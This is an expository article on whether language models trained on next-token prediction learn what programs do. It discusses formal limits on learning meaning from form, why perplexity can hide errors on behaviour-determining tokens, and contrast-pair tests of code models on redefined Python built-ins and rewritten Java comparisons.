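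The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It becomes very good at predicting their messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to.

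Bender and Koller make a more precise version of their argument for programs, taking the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They agree that this test is unfair, and say that this is their point, because the training data lack the information it requires.

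They then discuss an objection from colleagues: the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which state inputs and outputs. They concede that a learner could in principle get the meaning of Java from these tests. But they add that the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret unit tests, and that the learner would then have more than form.

That condition seems too strong for a model trained on next-token prediction. Training penalises a wrong value after `==` whether or not anyone has told the model what a test is, and one way to avoid the penalty is to work out the result. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this. Jin and Rinard found signs that their small model had learned intermediate program states, but every program in its training text came with five input-output pairs, unlike ordinary code. The concession also makes the argument much weaker for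 real code than for the imagined corpus, since a single line such as `assert 2 + 3 == 5` conflicts with reading `+` as subtraction.

### What assertions can teach in principle

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalises the dispute about unit tests. Its learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given piece of surrounding code, and always gets a true answer. A corpus offers far less, because it contains only the assertions that programmers happened to write. The learner must convert each expression into a representation after finitely many questions. A separate procedure, which cannot ask questions, must then decide from the representations whether two expressions are equal in a given context. If one learner can do this for every language in a class, it can emulate the meaning of that class.

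A learner can give expressions with the same value the same representation when the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Sums of whole numbers are an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as its expression, then uses that string's position as the representation. The search stops at the same string for `2+6` and `4+4`, so they get the same number. It always stops eventually because the expression itself is on the list, but the learner may have to ask about an enormous number of strings first.

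Variables break strong transparency, because `x` can be 2 in one place and 6 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a class of languages without this property in which emulation is impossible. Its programs look like this, with an ordinary number in place of `n`:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

The value of `M` is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and it can be infinite. The learner has to find out when `leq()` equals `True`. Suppose it tests n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and `leq()` equals `True` each time. These results fit an infinite `M`, but they also fit an `M` of 1,001. The learner has to stop testing at some number, and a finite `M` just above that number will always fit the results too. It will then have the same representations for two languages in which `leq()` has different values for every larger `n`.

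Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not give enough information to emulate meaning fully, and see this as strengthening Bender and Koller's case. But their result assumes that emulation must be correct on every program and that `n` can be arbitrarily large. If `n` stays below a million, about 20 questions are enough to find `M` by repeated halving. The learner must also handle every language in the class without knowing which one it has been given. A class with only one language can always be emulated if its meanings are computable. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect learner for certain infinite families of languages, but it does not show that a model cannot learn most of what Python programs do.

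In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on roughly 800 million equations between logical expressions, such as one stating that "true and false" equals "false or false". A probe on the model's activations was 98.8% accurate at determining whether two unseen expressions had the same value, compared with 49.9% for an untrained network. When the researchers changed the language so that an expression's value depended on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

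The probe reached 98.8% only when the training text also contained each equation in reverse and each expression set equal to itself. Without these additions it did no better than chance, even though the text still had many true equations. So a model can fail to learn something even when its training text contains the information it needs.

### Meaning in the choices of authors

Another reply to Bender and Koller applies even to text without explicit assertions. People try to be truthful and informative, so what they write next depends on the meaning of what they have already written. After "I have two cats", a writer is unlikely to write "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. A model has to learn such patterns to predict the text well.

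Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a version of this. They considered entailment, the relation in which one sentence cannot be true without the other being true as well. They assumed that speakers weigh the information in a sentence against its cost and gain nothing by repeating what is already clear. Under these assumptions, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

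$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, adding y after x is then as pointless as saying y twice. A model that knew the true probabilities of all texts would thus implicitly know which sentences entail which. Counting sentences in a corpus is no substitute for such a model. By their estimate, the method would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to work for sentences of four words, and 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten.

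Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the formula to the probabilities of real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences clearly better than chance on several standard datasets, but mostly in the opposite direction from the theory. Entailed continuations tended to be more probable, and only a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or", matched the theory. A likely reason is that people repeat points for emphasis and end explanations with a summary. In ordinary text, at least one sentence in 1,000 followed from the sentences before it, while speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000.

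Models with fewer bits per byte on web text also separated the sentences better. This is the most direct evidence here that better prediction goes with better knowledge of meaning, but the models differed in size, so the objection about scale applies again. The correlation was weaker in some cases when the researchers left out contradictions. Even the best models scored well short of perfect, which fits the view that prediction teaches part of the meaning.

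The wider debate is whether meaning has to involve something outside the text. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, which a model could learn from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided". On the sceptical side, Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. For example, when a builder shouts "Slab!", the word does not contain the request to bring one, and no amount of training text can supply what a listener learns from being at the building site.

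For programs, this limit depends on what the code uses. The output of the function `f` above is fully determined by its text, its input and the rules of Python. A program that reads a file or today's date is more like the builder's shout, since its output depends on facts that the text may not contain. When it doesn't contain them, the output has entropy even given the text, so failing to predict it does not show that a model lacks knowledge of the language.

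### No predictor is right about every program

Even for programs that need nothing from outside, no method can always predict behaviour. The classic example is the halting problem: deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that someone has written a function `halts` that always answers correctly. Then consider this program:

```
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
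        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` returns yes, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns no, `contrary` stops at once. The answer is wrong either way, so a `halts` that is always correct cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so it also applies if `halts` passes the code to a language model and returns the more probable answer.

Every computable predictor of whether programs halt is wrong about infinitely many programs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains why. If a predictor were wrong about only finitely many programs, one could store the right answers for those programs in a table and use the predictor for all the others. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

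Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. Unless the answer is the same for all programs, no algorithm can always get it right. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether two programs are equivalent. No algorithm can therefore perfectly sort programs by what they do, which is one of the abilities people may mean by understanding semantics.

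These theorems apply to any algorithm, including the tools engineers use to verify software, so they are not specific to language models. They also don't establish how often a predictor is wrong on the programs people actually write. Sultan and colleagues asked several models whether each of 2,328 C programs from a public verification contest always stops. GPT-5, a 2025 model with extensive training beyond next-token prediction, scored 0.98 out of 1 on the programs that always stop and 0.97 on those that may run forever. For programs that may run forever, it also had to describe an endless run in a form that a checking tool could verify. Only 41% of its correct verdicts on these programs came with a valid description, and the errors were in the content, since none of the descriptions had formatting errors.

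No person, tool or model can predict the behaviour of every program, so a usable definition of understanding has to set limits, for instance on the length of the programs or the number of steps they run. The theorems no longer apply within such limits, because running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it stops within 1,000 steps. An interpreter can then supply the right answer for every test program, and the test is how often the model agrees with it.

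## How averaging and confidence hide errors about behaviour

Because behaviour-determined tokens are a small share of ordinary code, a model can get one badly wrong and still have nearly the same perplexity as a model that gets it right. Measuring perplexity only on these tokens would not fully solve the problem. Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right, so the more accurate of two models can have the higher perplexity.

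### One wrong operator in 200 tokens

Take a function of 200 tokens that handles withdrawals from a bank account and contains this line:

```
if amount <= balance:
```

With `<` in place of `<=`, the function would reject a withdrawal of the whole balance. Suppose model C gives `<=` a probability of 0.9, while model D gives it 0.1 and puts most of the rest on `<`. The two models give identical probabilities to the other 199 tokens. If each model chose its most probable operator, C would write the correct program and D would write the bug.

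Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the shared tokens cancel when we divide one perplexity by the other:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of D}}{\text{perplexity of C}} = \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{1/200} = 9^{1/200} \approx 1.011$$

On the 200-token function, D's perplexity is 1.1% higher than C's, for example 2.02 instead of 2.00. In a file of 2,000 tokens, the gap shrinks to 0.11%. Even if D gave the correct operator a probability of only 0.001, its perplexity on the function would be 3.5% higher than C's.

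The error adds log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits to D's total loss, but a small advantage on other tokens can offset it. Suppose that 40 of the tokens are comments and layout, and that D gives each of them a probability of 0.53 where C gives 0.50. D's loss on these tokens is 3.36 bits lower than C's, so D now has the lower perplexity even though it would still write the bug.

Suppose D makes one such error in every function of this length. At three characters per token, the errors add 0.0053 bits per character. On the line Huang and colleagues fitted to 28 models, that corresponds to a drop of about 1.3 points in coding score, but D would fail every problem whose tests check the boundary case.

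Program repair provides a real example, though a very small one. Samant (2025), in *Syntax Is Not Enough*, trained a model with 60.5 million parameters on 52,364 pairs of buggy and corrected Java methods. Its loss on unseen pairs fell to 0.076, a perplexity of about 1.08. In ten test cases that Samant inspected by hand, the model never reproduced the programmer's fix, and in eight it copied the buggy code unchanged. One of those bugs was a single wrong variable. A corrected method usually shares most of its tokens with the buggy one, so a model that has learned to copy predicts nearly all of them. (An exact match is a strict test, since it also rejects correct repairs with different formatting.)

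Real code also contains tokens that raise perplexity far more than a wrong operator does but have little to do with behaviour. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026), in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, measured the perplexity of each token in 50 Java methods with a code model of 7 billion parameters. Most tokens were easy to predict, but a few were extremely hard. Within a typical category of token, such as variables or literals, the perplexity at the 95th percentile was about 75 times the median. Some of the spikes fell on conditions and loops, and others on type names, literals and separators. A rare type name with a probability of 0.0001 adds 13.3 bits to the total log loss, more than four times the difference between C and D.

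### A more accurate model can have a higher perplexity

Averaging hides an error because there are so many other tokens. Confidence causes a separate problem, which remains even when a text has only one token worth scoring. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, isolate it with a simple case. A model repeatedly chooses between two options and always gives its preferred option the same probability c, its confidence. It is right in a fraction a of the cases. When it is right, the correct option had probability c and the loss is −ln c. When it is wrong, the correct option had probability 1 − c and the loss is −ln(1 − c). The average loss is therefore

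$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

Four combinations of accuracy and confidence show what follows from this formula.

| Accuracy (a) | Confidence (c) | Loss | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.592 | 1.81 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 73% | 0.7 | 0.585 | 1.80 |

When there are two options, a model that is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.6 has lower perplexity than one that is right 90% of the time at confidence 0.999, so choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. The more accurate model's perplexity is 2.00, the same as that of a model that always gives each option a probability of one half.

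This happens because the loss is logarithmic. Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.999 lowers the loss on each correct answer by 0.51 but raises it on each wrong answer by 5.99. Setting the two models' average losses equal shows that a model with confidence 0.999 has to be right more than 91.4% of the time to have a lower perplexity than the 80% model. Conversely, the model in the last row of the table is right only 73% of the time, with confidence 0.7, yet has a slightly lower perplexity than the 80% model, because the 80% model is less confident than its accuracy justifies.

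Perplexity measures the quality of probabilities, so it correctly penalises a probability of 0.999 for answers that are wrong one time in ten. If confidence always matched accuracy, the formula would put the models in the right order. But the second and third rows could describe models that give exactly the same answers, so the difference between 1.38 and 2.00 is misleading for someone who wants to know whether a model can tell `<` from `<=`.

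A model's mean loss can rise much faster than its error rate. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the training data, the mean loss on the correct answers rose by 60%, to 0.346, while the error rate rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. By then the model predicted the typical answer token almost perfectly, but its loss on a small share of tokens kept growing and pulled up the mean. Over all 12 passes, the correlation between mean loss and error rate was only 0.27.

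The same researchers found that mean loss predicted story quality very well in a more ordinary setting. Across 18 snapshots of small story-writing models that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, mean loss had a correlation of −0.977 with the quality scores another language model gave their stories. The correlation weakened to about −0.2 across 15 snapshots that mostly came from distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce another model's probabilities. This fits the earlier comparisons of coding scores, where differences in training goals also weakened the relation.

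### A proof that some failures barely affect perplexity

Veličković and colleagues also proved that averaging must sometimes hide a failure completely. Their theorem covers transformers in which each position can draw only on earlier ones. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models. The task is to copy a string of bits, so given `01010|`, the model has to output `01010`.

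The theorem assumes that the numbers encoding each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the text is, which is true of the most common methods. It also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable bit and that no probability falls below some tiny fixed value. Finally, it assumes that the model correctly copies every initial stretch of some infinite string of bits, S, with a probability of at least 1 − γ for each bit. The proof has four steps.

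1. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved that a small enough change to a prompt can change such a network's next-token probabilities only slightly. The change has to affect less than a certain fraction of the tokens and leave the last one alone. That fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the prompt, so in a long enough prompt, changing a single token is always a small change. Roughly, each layer takes a weighted average over the earlier positions, and the share of any one position shrinks as the text grows.
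2. Take a long initial stretch of S and flip one bit. Call the result S′.
3. Ask the model to copy S′. The prompt differs from the earlier one in a single place, so the probabilities for the first output bit are almost the same, and the model outputs the first bit of S. The same reasoning then applies to the second bit and every later one. The model therefore outputs S in full, which is wrong at the flipped position.
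4. Compute the perplexity of the correct answer S′. All but one of its bits have nearly the same probability as they had for S. The remaining bit may have a very low probability, but its loss has an upper limit, and dividing by the length of the string makes its contribution as small as we like.

Suppose the model gives each bit of S a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit in S′ a probability of 0.001. At 1,000 bits, the perplexity is 1.001 for S and 1.008 for S′. At 10,000 bits, the values are 1.001 and 1.002. The model copies S perfectly but never copies S′ correctly. If it copies S with complete certainty, the perplexity of the failed copies tends to 1, the best possible value.

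The theorem gives no length for the string, which for a given model may be far longer than any prompt people use. Pasten and colleagues also note that their result does not cover networks that sharpen their attention as the text gets longer, or models that write out more intermediate steps for longer inputs. The failure need not be hard to find, since anyone who compares the output with the input will see the wrong bit.

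### Tests on copying and parity

Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B. S was a row of 0s, and S′ was the same row with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew longer, both models' probabilities for the two became more alike. The probability of continuing the 0s stayed high at most lengths, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, and the two log-perplexities moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its answer too early.

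A second experiment, on confidence, used the parity task, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a copy every 100 training steps, and tested the copies on new strings. On strings of familiar lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate.

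On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity tended to go with lower accuracy. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident. The change in length is an example of distribution shift, a difference between training and test data. Training had made the model more confident, which was justified on familiar strings but not on longer ones, where each confident mistake raised perplexity sharply.

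The experiment shows that the order can reverse under distribution shift, but not how often this happens. The evidence is limited to one small model on one task, parity, which is a hard case by design because transformers are known to have trouble extending it to longer strings.

### What carries over to code

None of these tasks involves code, and the results carry over to different degrees. The arithmetic of averaging holds for any text. The confidence formula assumes two options and constant confidence, whereas a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens with varying confidence, so the formula's exact break-even points don't apply to code. The asymmetry still applies, because perplexity on code is computed with the same logarithm.

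The first step of the proof applies to some programs directly. Parity is easy to write in Python, where `^` is the exclusive-or operator:

```
x = 0
x = x ^ 1
x = x ^ 0
x = x ^ 1
print(x)
```

The operation `x ^ 1` switches `x` between 0 and 1, and `x ^ 0` leaves it unchanged. If a program starts with `x` as 0 or 1, applies a series of these operations and prints the result, switching any one of the digits after `^` between 0 and 1 changes the output. If the program has enough such lines, a transformer that must give the output immediately will give almost the same output probabilities before and after the change. So if it is confidently right about one version, it is wrong about the other. Most real functions are short, and few depend so strongly on every line, so this limit applies to extreme cases and doesn't predict how models handle everyday code.

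Pasten and colleagues ran one test on ordinary Python, though it concerned syntax rather than behaviour. They took 100 functions and made a second version of each in which one changed token, such as `for` in place of `=`, caused a syntax error. They asked models whether each version would compile. The answer should have changed for every function, but it changed for only 21% with Llama 3 8B Instruct and for none with phi-4, which was trained extensively on code. Even o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning, missed the difference in at least a fifth of the functions. Today's models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but the result still shows that a model can be nearly insensitive to one decisive token in a prompt of practical length.

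For code, distribution shift could mean longer programs than usual, an unfamiliar library, or a familiar algorithm in an unusual form. The strong correlations between bits per character and coding scores came from recent GitHub code and standard programming problems, which resemble the models' training data. The parity experiment suggests that the same ranking may not hold for code that looks very different.

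### Scoring only the tokens that matter

Some simple alternatives to the mean also fail to single out the important tokens. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median loss alongside the mean, and in their fact-learning experiment the median had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate. But rare tokens have almost no effect on the median, so C and D have the same or nearly the same median loss whatever D does with the operator. Rong and colleagues instead took the largest perplexity spike in each piece of code. Neither the spike nor the average reliably indicated which methods people found hard to understand. Their study measured human understanding, but it confirms that a high-perplexity token is not necessarily an important one.

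A more careful method is LongPPL, which Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, developed to measure how well models use very long texts. It scores only key tokens, which are the tokens that a model can predict much better when it sees the distant context. A separate, strong model selects them. For each token, it computes one probability from the full preceding text and another from only about the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as key if it meets two conditions:

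$$\ln p_{\text{full}} - \ln p_{\text{short}} > 2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln p_{\text{full}} > -2$$

LongPPL is the ordinary perplexity of the model under test, computed only over key tokens. A token is key if the distant context makes it at least 7.4 times more probable and the strong model gives it a probability above 0.135 given the full context. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full context.

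Fang and colleagues measured the perplexity of nine models on government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three benchmarks of long-text ability. Ordinary perplexity was a poor guide to those scores, with correlations of −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33. With LongPPL the correlations were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84. In a later evaluation on government reports, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) counted only 1.42% of the tokens as key.

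So perplexity can track an ability closely, but the choice of tokens is crucial. When Fang and colleagues dropped the second condition, the correlation almost disappeared. When each model selected its own key tokens, most models had nearly the same score.

LongPPL as it stands would not fix this problem for code, because it selects tokens that depend on distant text rather than on program behaviour. For example, if the line `assert f(2) == 11` comes directly below the function `f` from the previous section, the short context already contains the whole function, so the two probabilities are equal and the 11 is not a key token. No file shorter than 4,096 tokens has any key tokens. In a longer file, LongPPL would select many names defined thousands of tokens earlier, which a model can predict by copying.

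Shortening the window to a few tokens would let the 11 meet the first condition, because the body of `f` would then lie outside the short context. Every variable name and phrase that repeats from a few lines above would meet it too. The second condition would still remove the cases that matter most, where the strong model cannot work out the result. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten values, it gives the right one 0.1, below the threshold of 0.135. The method would then discard the token as too hard, although an interpreter would get it right every time.

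Other results also suggest that LongPPL does not suit short texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL often became unstable on texts with fewer than 10 key tokens, and excludes those texts. Most single functions probably have fewer than 10. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared different styles of written-out reasoning. LongPPL with windows of 64 and 256 tokens gave rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

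Fang and colleagues also used the idea in training by giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. This raised accuracy on one retrieval benchmark by up to 22 percentage points. On code completion, scores after 200 training steps differed from those of ordinary training by 0, −1.1 and +1.1 points in three set-ups. Code completion may depend less on distant text than retrieval does, but these results provide no evidence that these are the right tokens to emphasise for code.

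Selecting better tokens would not solve the problem of confidence. Veličković and colleagues expect LongPPL to avoid much of the dilution because it averages over far fewer tokens, but they argue that perplexity itself favours less confident models. Behaviour-determined tokens have only one right value, so one can guard against this by reporting, alongside the loss, how often the model's most probable token is correct. In the table above, this count would rank the 90% models first regardless of their confidence.

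The choice of tokens to score should depend on what happens when the program runs. The value in a passing assertion is suitable because an interpreter can confirm it. Another suitable target is the place where a correct program differs from a faulty copy, such as the `<=` in the withdrawal function. Scoring only the `<=` leaves the other 199 tokens out of the comparison.

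## Comparing the probabilities of programs that behave differently

The two versions of the withdrawal function, one with `<=` and one with `<`, form a contrast pair, meaning two nearly identical programs of which only one behaves correctly. Researchers can compute the probability a model gives to each program in such a pair and check whether the correct one gets the higher probability, instead of averaging the model's loss over whole files. When they say that a model prefers a program, they mean only that the model gives it the higher probability.

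### Building a contrast pair

Take a function that returns a ratio, or `None` if the denominator is zero:

```
def safe_ratio(a, b):
    """Return a / b, or None if b is zero."""
    if b == 0:
        return None
    return a / b
```

A faulty copy of a function has `!=` in place of `==`. The function's first line and description are the prompt, and the correct and faulty bodies are the continuations to compare. The prompt has to make clear which body is correct. In the withdrawal function, for example, `<` is a mistake only if the bank lets customers empty their accounts, so the prompt has to include that rule.

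The next step is to run both versions. With inputs 6 and 3, the correct function returns 2.0 and the faulty one returns `None`, so the pair is usable. This check matters because some small edits don't change the test results. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) replaced one token in each of 3,568 programs with a random token of the same kind, and about 10% of the altered programs still passed all their tests.

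The model then scores each body after the same prompt. The score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the margin is the difference between the two sums:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i} \ln p(c_i \mid \text{prompt}, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \ln p(w_j \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

Here c stands for the tokens of the correct body and w for those of the wrong one. A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct program. Suppose a model gives the parts of the two bodies these probabilities (invented, with everything else at probability 1):

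| Part of the body | Correct (`==`) | Faulty (`!=`) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| `return None` | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| `return a / b` | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Whole body | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

The correct body is 100 times as probable, a margin of 4.6. The operator alone gives a ratio of only 1.7. A model that predicts from left to right assigns a probability to the operator before it reaches the `return` lines, and `if b != 0:` is a valid start for a function that does the division first. It becomes a mistake only when `return None` follows. Tokens before the change cancel out, but tokens after it can provide most of the evidence, so the sum has to include them.

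The two bodies should also have the same number of tokens where possible, because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability. Dividing by length does not solve this, since adding easily predicted tokens could then improve a program's score.

### What the comparison controls for, and what it doesn't

Both programs have the same names, comments and layout, and the model uses the same tokeniser for both. In the withdrawal example, model D made up for its wrong operator by predicting comments slightly better than model C. That can't happen here, because each model's score for one program is compared with its own score for the other. The sign of the margin also doesn't depend on how confident the model is in general.

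Frequency still affects this comparison. Programmers write `if b == 0: return None` far more often than the faulty version, so a model could assign the correct function a higher probability just because its text is more common. The n-gram results on buggy code showed that frequency and correctness are often correlated. Researchers can separate them by changing the context so that the more common text is wrong. Two experiments from 2023 did this in different ways and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

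### Python functions with exchanged names

Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, illustrate their test with this prompt:

```
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` displays its argument, so the correct body is `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` would display `x` and then cause an error by trying to measure the length of `None`.

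The researchers collected 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub repositories. Each function had a description and used at least two built-in functions. For each one, they chose two of its built-ins at random and added a line at the top that swapped them. This made the original body wrong and the same body with the two names swapped correct. They then compared the probabilities that several families of models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, assigned to the two bodies.

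Every model gave the wrong body the higher probability every time, and in some families the margin was wider for larger models. The researchers measured this trend as the correlation between the logarithm of a model's size and the logarithm of its loss on the choice, so a positive number means larger models did worse.

| Model family | Correlation between size and loss |
| --- | --- |
| OPT (Meta, mostly English text) | 0.94 |
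| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT (GPT-3 with further training on human-written examples) | 0.94 |
| CodeGen, several programming languages (Salesforce) | 0.46 |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | 0.10 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 0.01 |

Most families had only four to six sizes, and the −1.00 for Codex comes from two models. Still, the three families at the top are a reason for caution about relying on perplexity. Larger models in a family normally predict ordinary text better, so in these families better prediction probably went with a stronger preference for the wrong program. Extra training on Python didn't help CodeGen, whose Python versions did worse than the multi-language models they came from.

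Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow word associations rather than on an understanding of Python's semantics. The result does show that the models followed a strong habit over an explicit redefinition. But lines like `len, print = print, len` are so rare in real code that learning to handle them would hardly lower the training loss, so this is also a case of distribution shift. The shift is not purely artificial, since some popular libraries redefine built-in names.

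The researchers made the pairs by substituting names and did not run them, so the two bodies in some pairs could behave the same, for instance if a function exchanged `list` and `tuple` and only looped over the result. The experiment also does not show whether the exchange influenced the probabilities. Scoring both bodies again without the first line would test this. If the margin in favour of the familiar body were 20 without the line and 12 with it, the model would have responded to the redefinition, though not enough to make the other body more probable.

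Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested four chat models from early 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Instant 1.1 and Claude 1.3. These services did not provide log-probabilities, so the researchers put both programs in one message and asked which was more likely to be correct, then repeated the question with the order reversed. The OpenAI models chose correctly less than 4% of the time and the Anthropic models 10 to 18%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The prompt allowed only the number of the chosen program as an answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. There seems to be no published rerun on models from 2025 or 2026, and these scores may no longer hold.

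### Java operators in rewritten code

Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, tested models that fill in a missing token using the code on both sides of it. They hid a comparison operator in a Java method and checked whether the model restored it. Then they rewrote the method so that it did the same thing with a different operator, and tested again. One kind of rewrite exchanges the two branches of an `if` statement:

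```
if (a == b) { return true; }  else { return false; }
if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

Another swaps the two sides of a comparison, so that `low <= high` becomes `high >= low`. The researchers checked the rewritten examples by hand and discarded comparisons in which a function call might have side effects. That left 1,425 examples with swapped branches and 9,126 with swapped sides.

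The models tested were RoBERTa, trained on English, and CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, trained on code. The table gives the percentage of operators each model restored correctly.

| Rewrite | Model | Original | Rewritten | Both versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branches exchanged | RoBERTa | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| | CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Sides exchanged | RoBERTa | 52.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
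| | CodeBERT | 93.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

The last column is the most informative because the right operator in the original is wrong in the rewritten version, so a model that always picked the most common operator would score 0 there. RoBERTa scores close to 0 on exchanged branches, while the code models get both versions right in most cases.

Ahmed and colleagues also replaced the names of local variables with uninformative ones such as `var1`. GraphCodeBERT still restored both operators in 64.6% of the examples with exchanged branches and 86.1% of those with exchanged sides. Moving the condition into a separate variable before the `if` statement lowered the score for exchanged branches more, to 52.5%. Memorising particular conditions does not fully explain the results, since GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 53% of the examples where neither condition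 appeared in its training data, compared with 85% where both did.

The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that the models learned a robust representation of what code computes. To choose between `==` and `!=`, a model needs to know how conditions relate to the code that follows them, and ordinary Java has plenty of examples of both `if (x == null)` and `if (x != null)` with their typical consequences. A model can learn these associations without being able to execute a method. The models' mistakes are consistent with this. When exchanging the branches meant that `<` should become `>=`, the models often chose `>`, which has the right direction but gives the wrong result when the two values are equal, the same kind of error as in the withdrawal function.

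### Why both results can hold

In the rewritten Java, every symbol kept its usual meaning. The code had an unusual arrangement, but knowledge of ordinary Java still pointed to the right operator. In the Python test, the prompt gave familiar names a new meaning, so the same kind of knowledge pointed to the wrong body. Both results are what one would expect from models that have learned how symbols normally relate to one another but that do not easily adjust when a program redefines them. (Changing the rules of a language in the prompt, instead of using a redefinition that the language allows, is a separate test.)

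The two tests also gave the models different information. Ahmed's models had access to the code after the gap, which contained most of the evidence. With only the 50 tokens after the hidden operator, GraphCodeBERT restored 82.1% of the original operators in `if` statements, and adding the 50 tokens before it raised this only to 85.1%. Miceli-Barone's test scored whole bodies from left to right (except for FLAN-T5, which takes the prompt as a separate input), so the models had to apply a single early line to every later use of the two names.

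Names can also matter when the code is correct. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes tests in which the researchers consistently renamed local variables, which leaves a program's behaviour unchanged. They report a tension between the help a model gets from informative names and the stable answers it should give after such renaming. They think word associations learned in training are a plausible cause, but say their tests do not identify the mechanism.

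### Improbable lines and real bugs

Contrast pairs also occur naturally, because every bug fix leaves a faulty version and a corrected one. Ray and colleagues compared such versions line by line. For fixes that deleted at most two lines, cross-entropy was about 1.7 bits per token higher on buggy lines than on other lines. When they included fixes that deleted up to 30 lines, the gap shrank to 0.8 bits, perhaps because large fixes also change lines that weren't faulty.

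One of their examples comes from Netty, a Java networking library. A programmer had called `setSuccess` where the file used `trySuccess` three times in similar places. The faulty line averaged 5.96 bits per token, and the corrected line 1.34. The n-gram model had no information about what either method does, but it kept counts from the same file, so the mistake was less probable because it broke a local pattern.

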